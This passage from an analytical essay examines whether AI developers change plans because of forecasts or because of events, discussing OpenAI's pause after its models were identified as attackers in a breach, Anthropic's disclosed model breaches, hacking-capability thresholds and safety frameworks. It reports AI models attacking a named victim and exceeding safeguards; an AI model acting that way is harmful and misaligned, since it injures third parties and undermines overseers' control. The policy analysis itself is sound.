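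So a forecast of danger led to a promise of closer observation. This makes sense for a company that can't slow the industry alone, since using outside evaluators requires much less sacrifice than a long pause and will produce evidence that competitors and governments can use. But the essay came out six weeks after Anthropic disclosed its own models' breaches, so it is hard to say whether Amodei's expectations about self-improvement or those incidents did more to produce the commitment.

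Like other company leaders, he has an interest in the outcome, since a coordinated slowdown could protect a leading company from competitors. But Anthropic would also be limiting its own sales, and the offer to admit evaluators lets outsiders check some of what he says.

Employees made their own appeal in the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They often see test results before anyone outside does and may risk their careers by speaking publicly, so officials have some reason to take them more seriously than an ordinary campaign group. But their credibility comes from where they work, not from a forecasting record. If the letter changed a company's plans, outside forecasters would deserve credit only if they had helped persuade its signers.

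### Measured events and predicted ones

Developers seem to respond more to events and test results than to outside forecasts. The best evidence is OpenAI's behaviour. It left some risky work unmonitored while a breach was only a possibility, then accepted a large increase in computing costs after one happened. In 2023, it had a forecast from people with good forecasting records and announced no change of plan.

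The two cases are only partly comparable. The GPT-4 forecasters considered a six-month delay to a finished product, whereas the breach at first led to a two-week pause in one kind of training and a somewhat longer hold on one large run. OpenAI might have accepted a two-week delay in 2023 if the forecasters had predicted a benefit from it.

Waiting for events can also be reasonable, because a breach shows that a company's safeguards have failed, while a forecast might be wrong. Under the cost-loss rule, a company should take more precautions when its estimate of the danger goes up.

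But a breach can also change a company's behaviour without changing its estimate of the probability of another attack. Once its models have attacked a named victim, the company may face lawsuits and investigations, so it expects to bear more of the loss from the next attack, which lowers its action threshold. Public pressure has a similar effect. OpenAI announced its August pause before Senator Hawley began his inquiry, but after the attack had been in the news for a month.

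Competition also affects the response. A company can pause more easily when its main competitor has the same problem, as OpenAI's did in August. A forecast reaches all the companies at once too, but each can wait for the others to react. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards.

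Selective disclosure may make forecasts look less influential than they are. Hugging Face had already made the attack public when OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers, so OpenAI had to say something. But a company that postpones a training run because of a forecast doesn't have to tell anyone. It may prefer not to, since people would ask why it hadn't acted on other forecasts.

Forecasts may also take effect much earlier. OpenAI had defined the Critical level for hacking by April 2025, at least 16 months before it thought a model might have reached it, so it already had a rule to consult when the evidence about Astra arrived. Somebody had to anticipate that capability before anyone could measure it, and METR's proposal for scaling policies helped establish the practice of deciding on a response in advance.

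OpenAI's response was less strict than its written rule, under which it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it said only that Astra *might* be Critical, and it continued some of the model's training under tighter security while it began to revise the framework.
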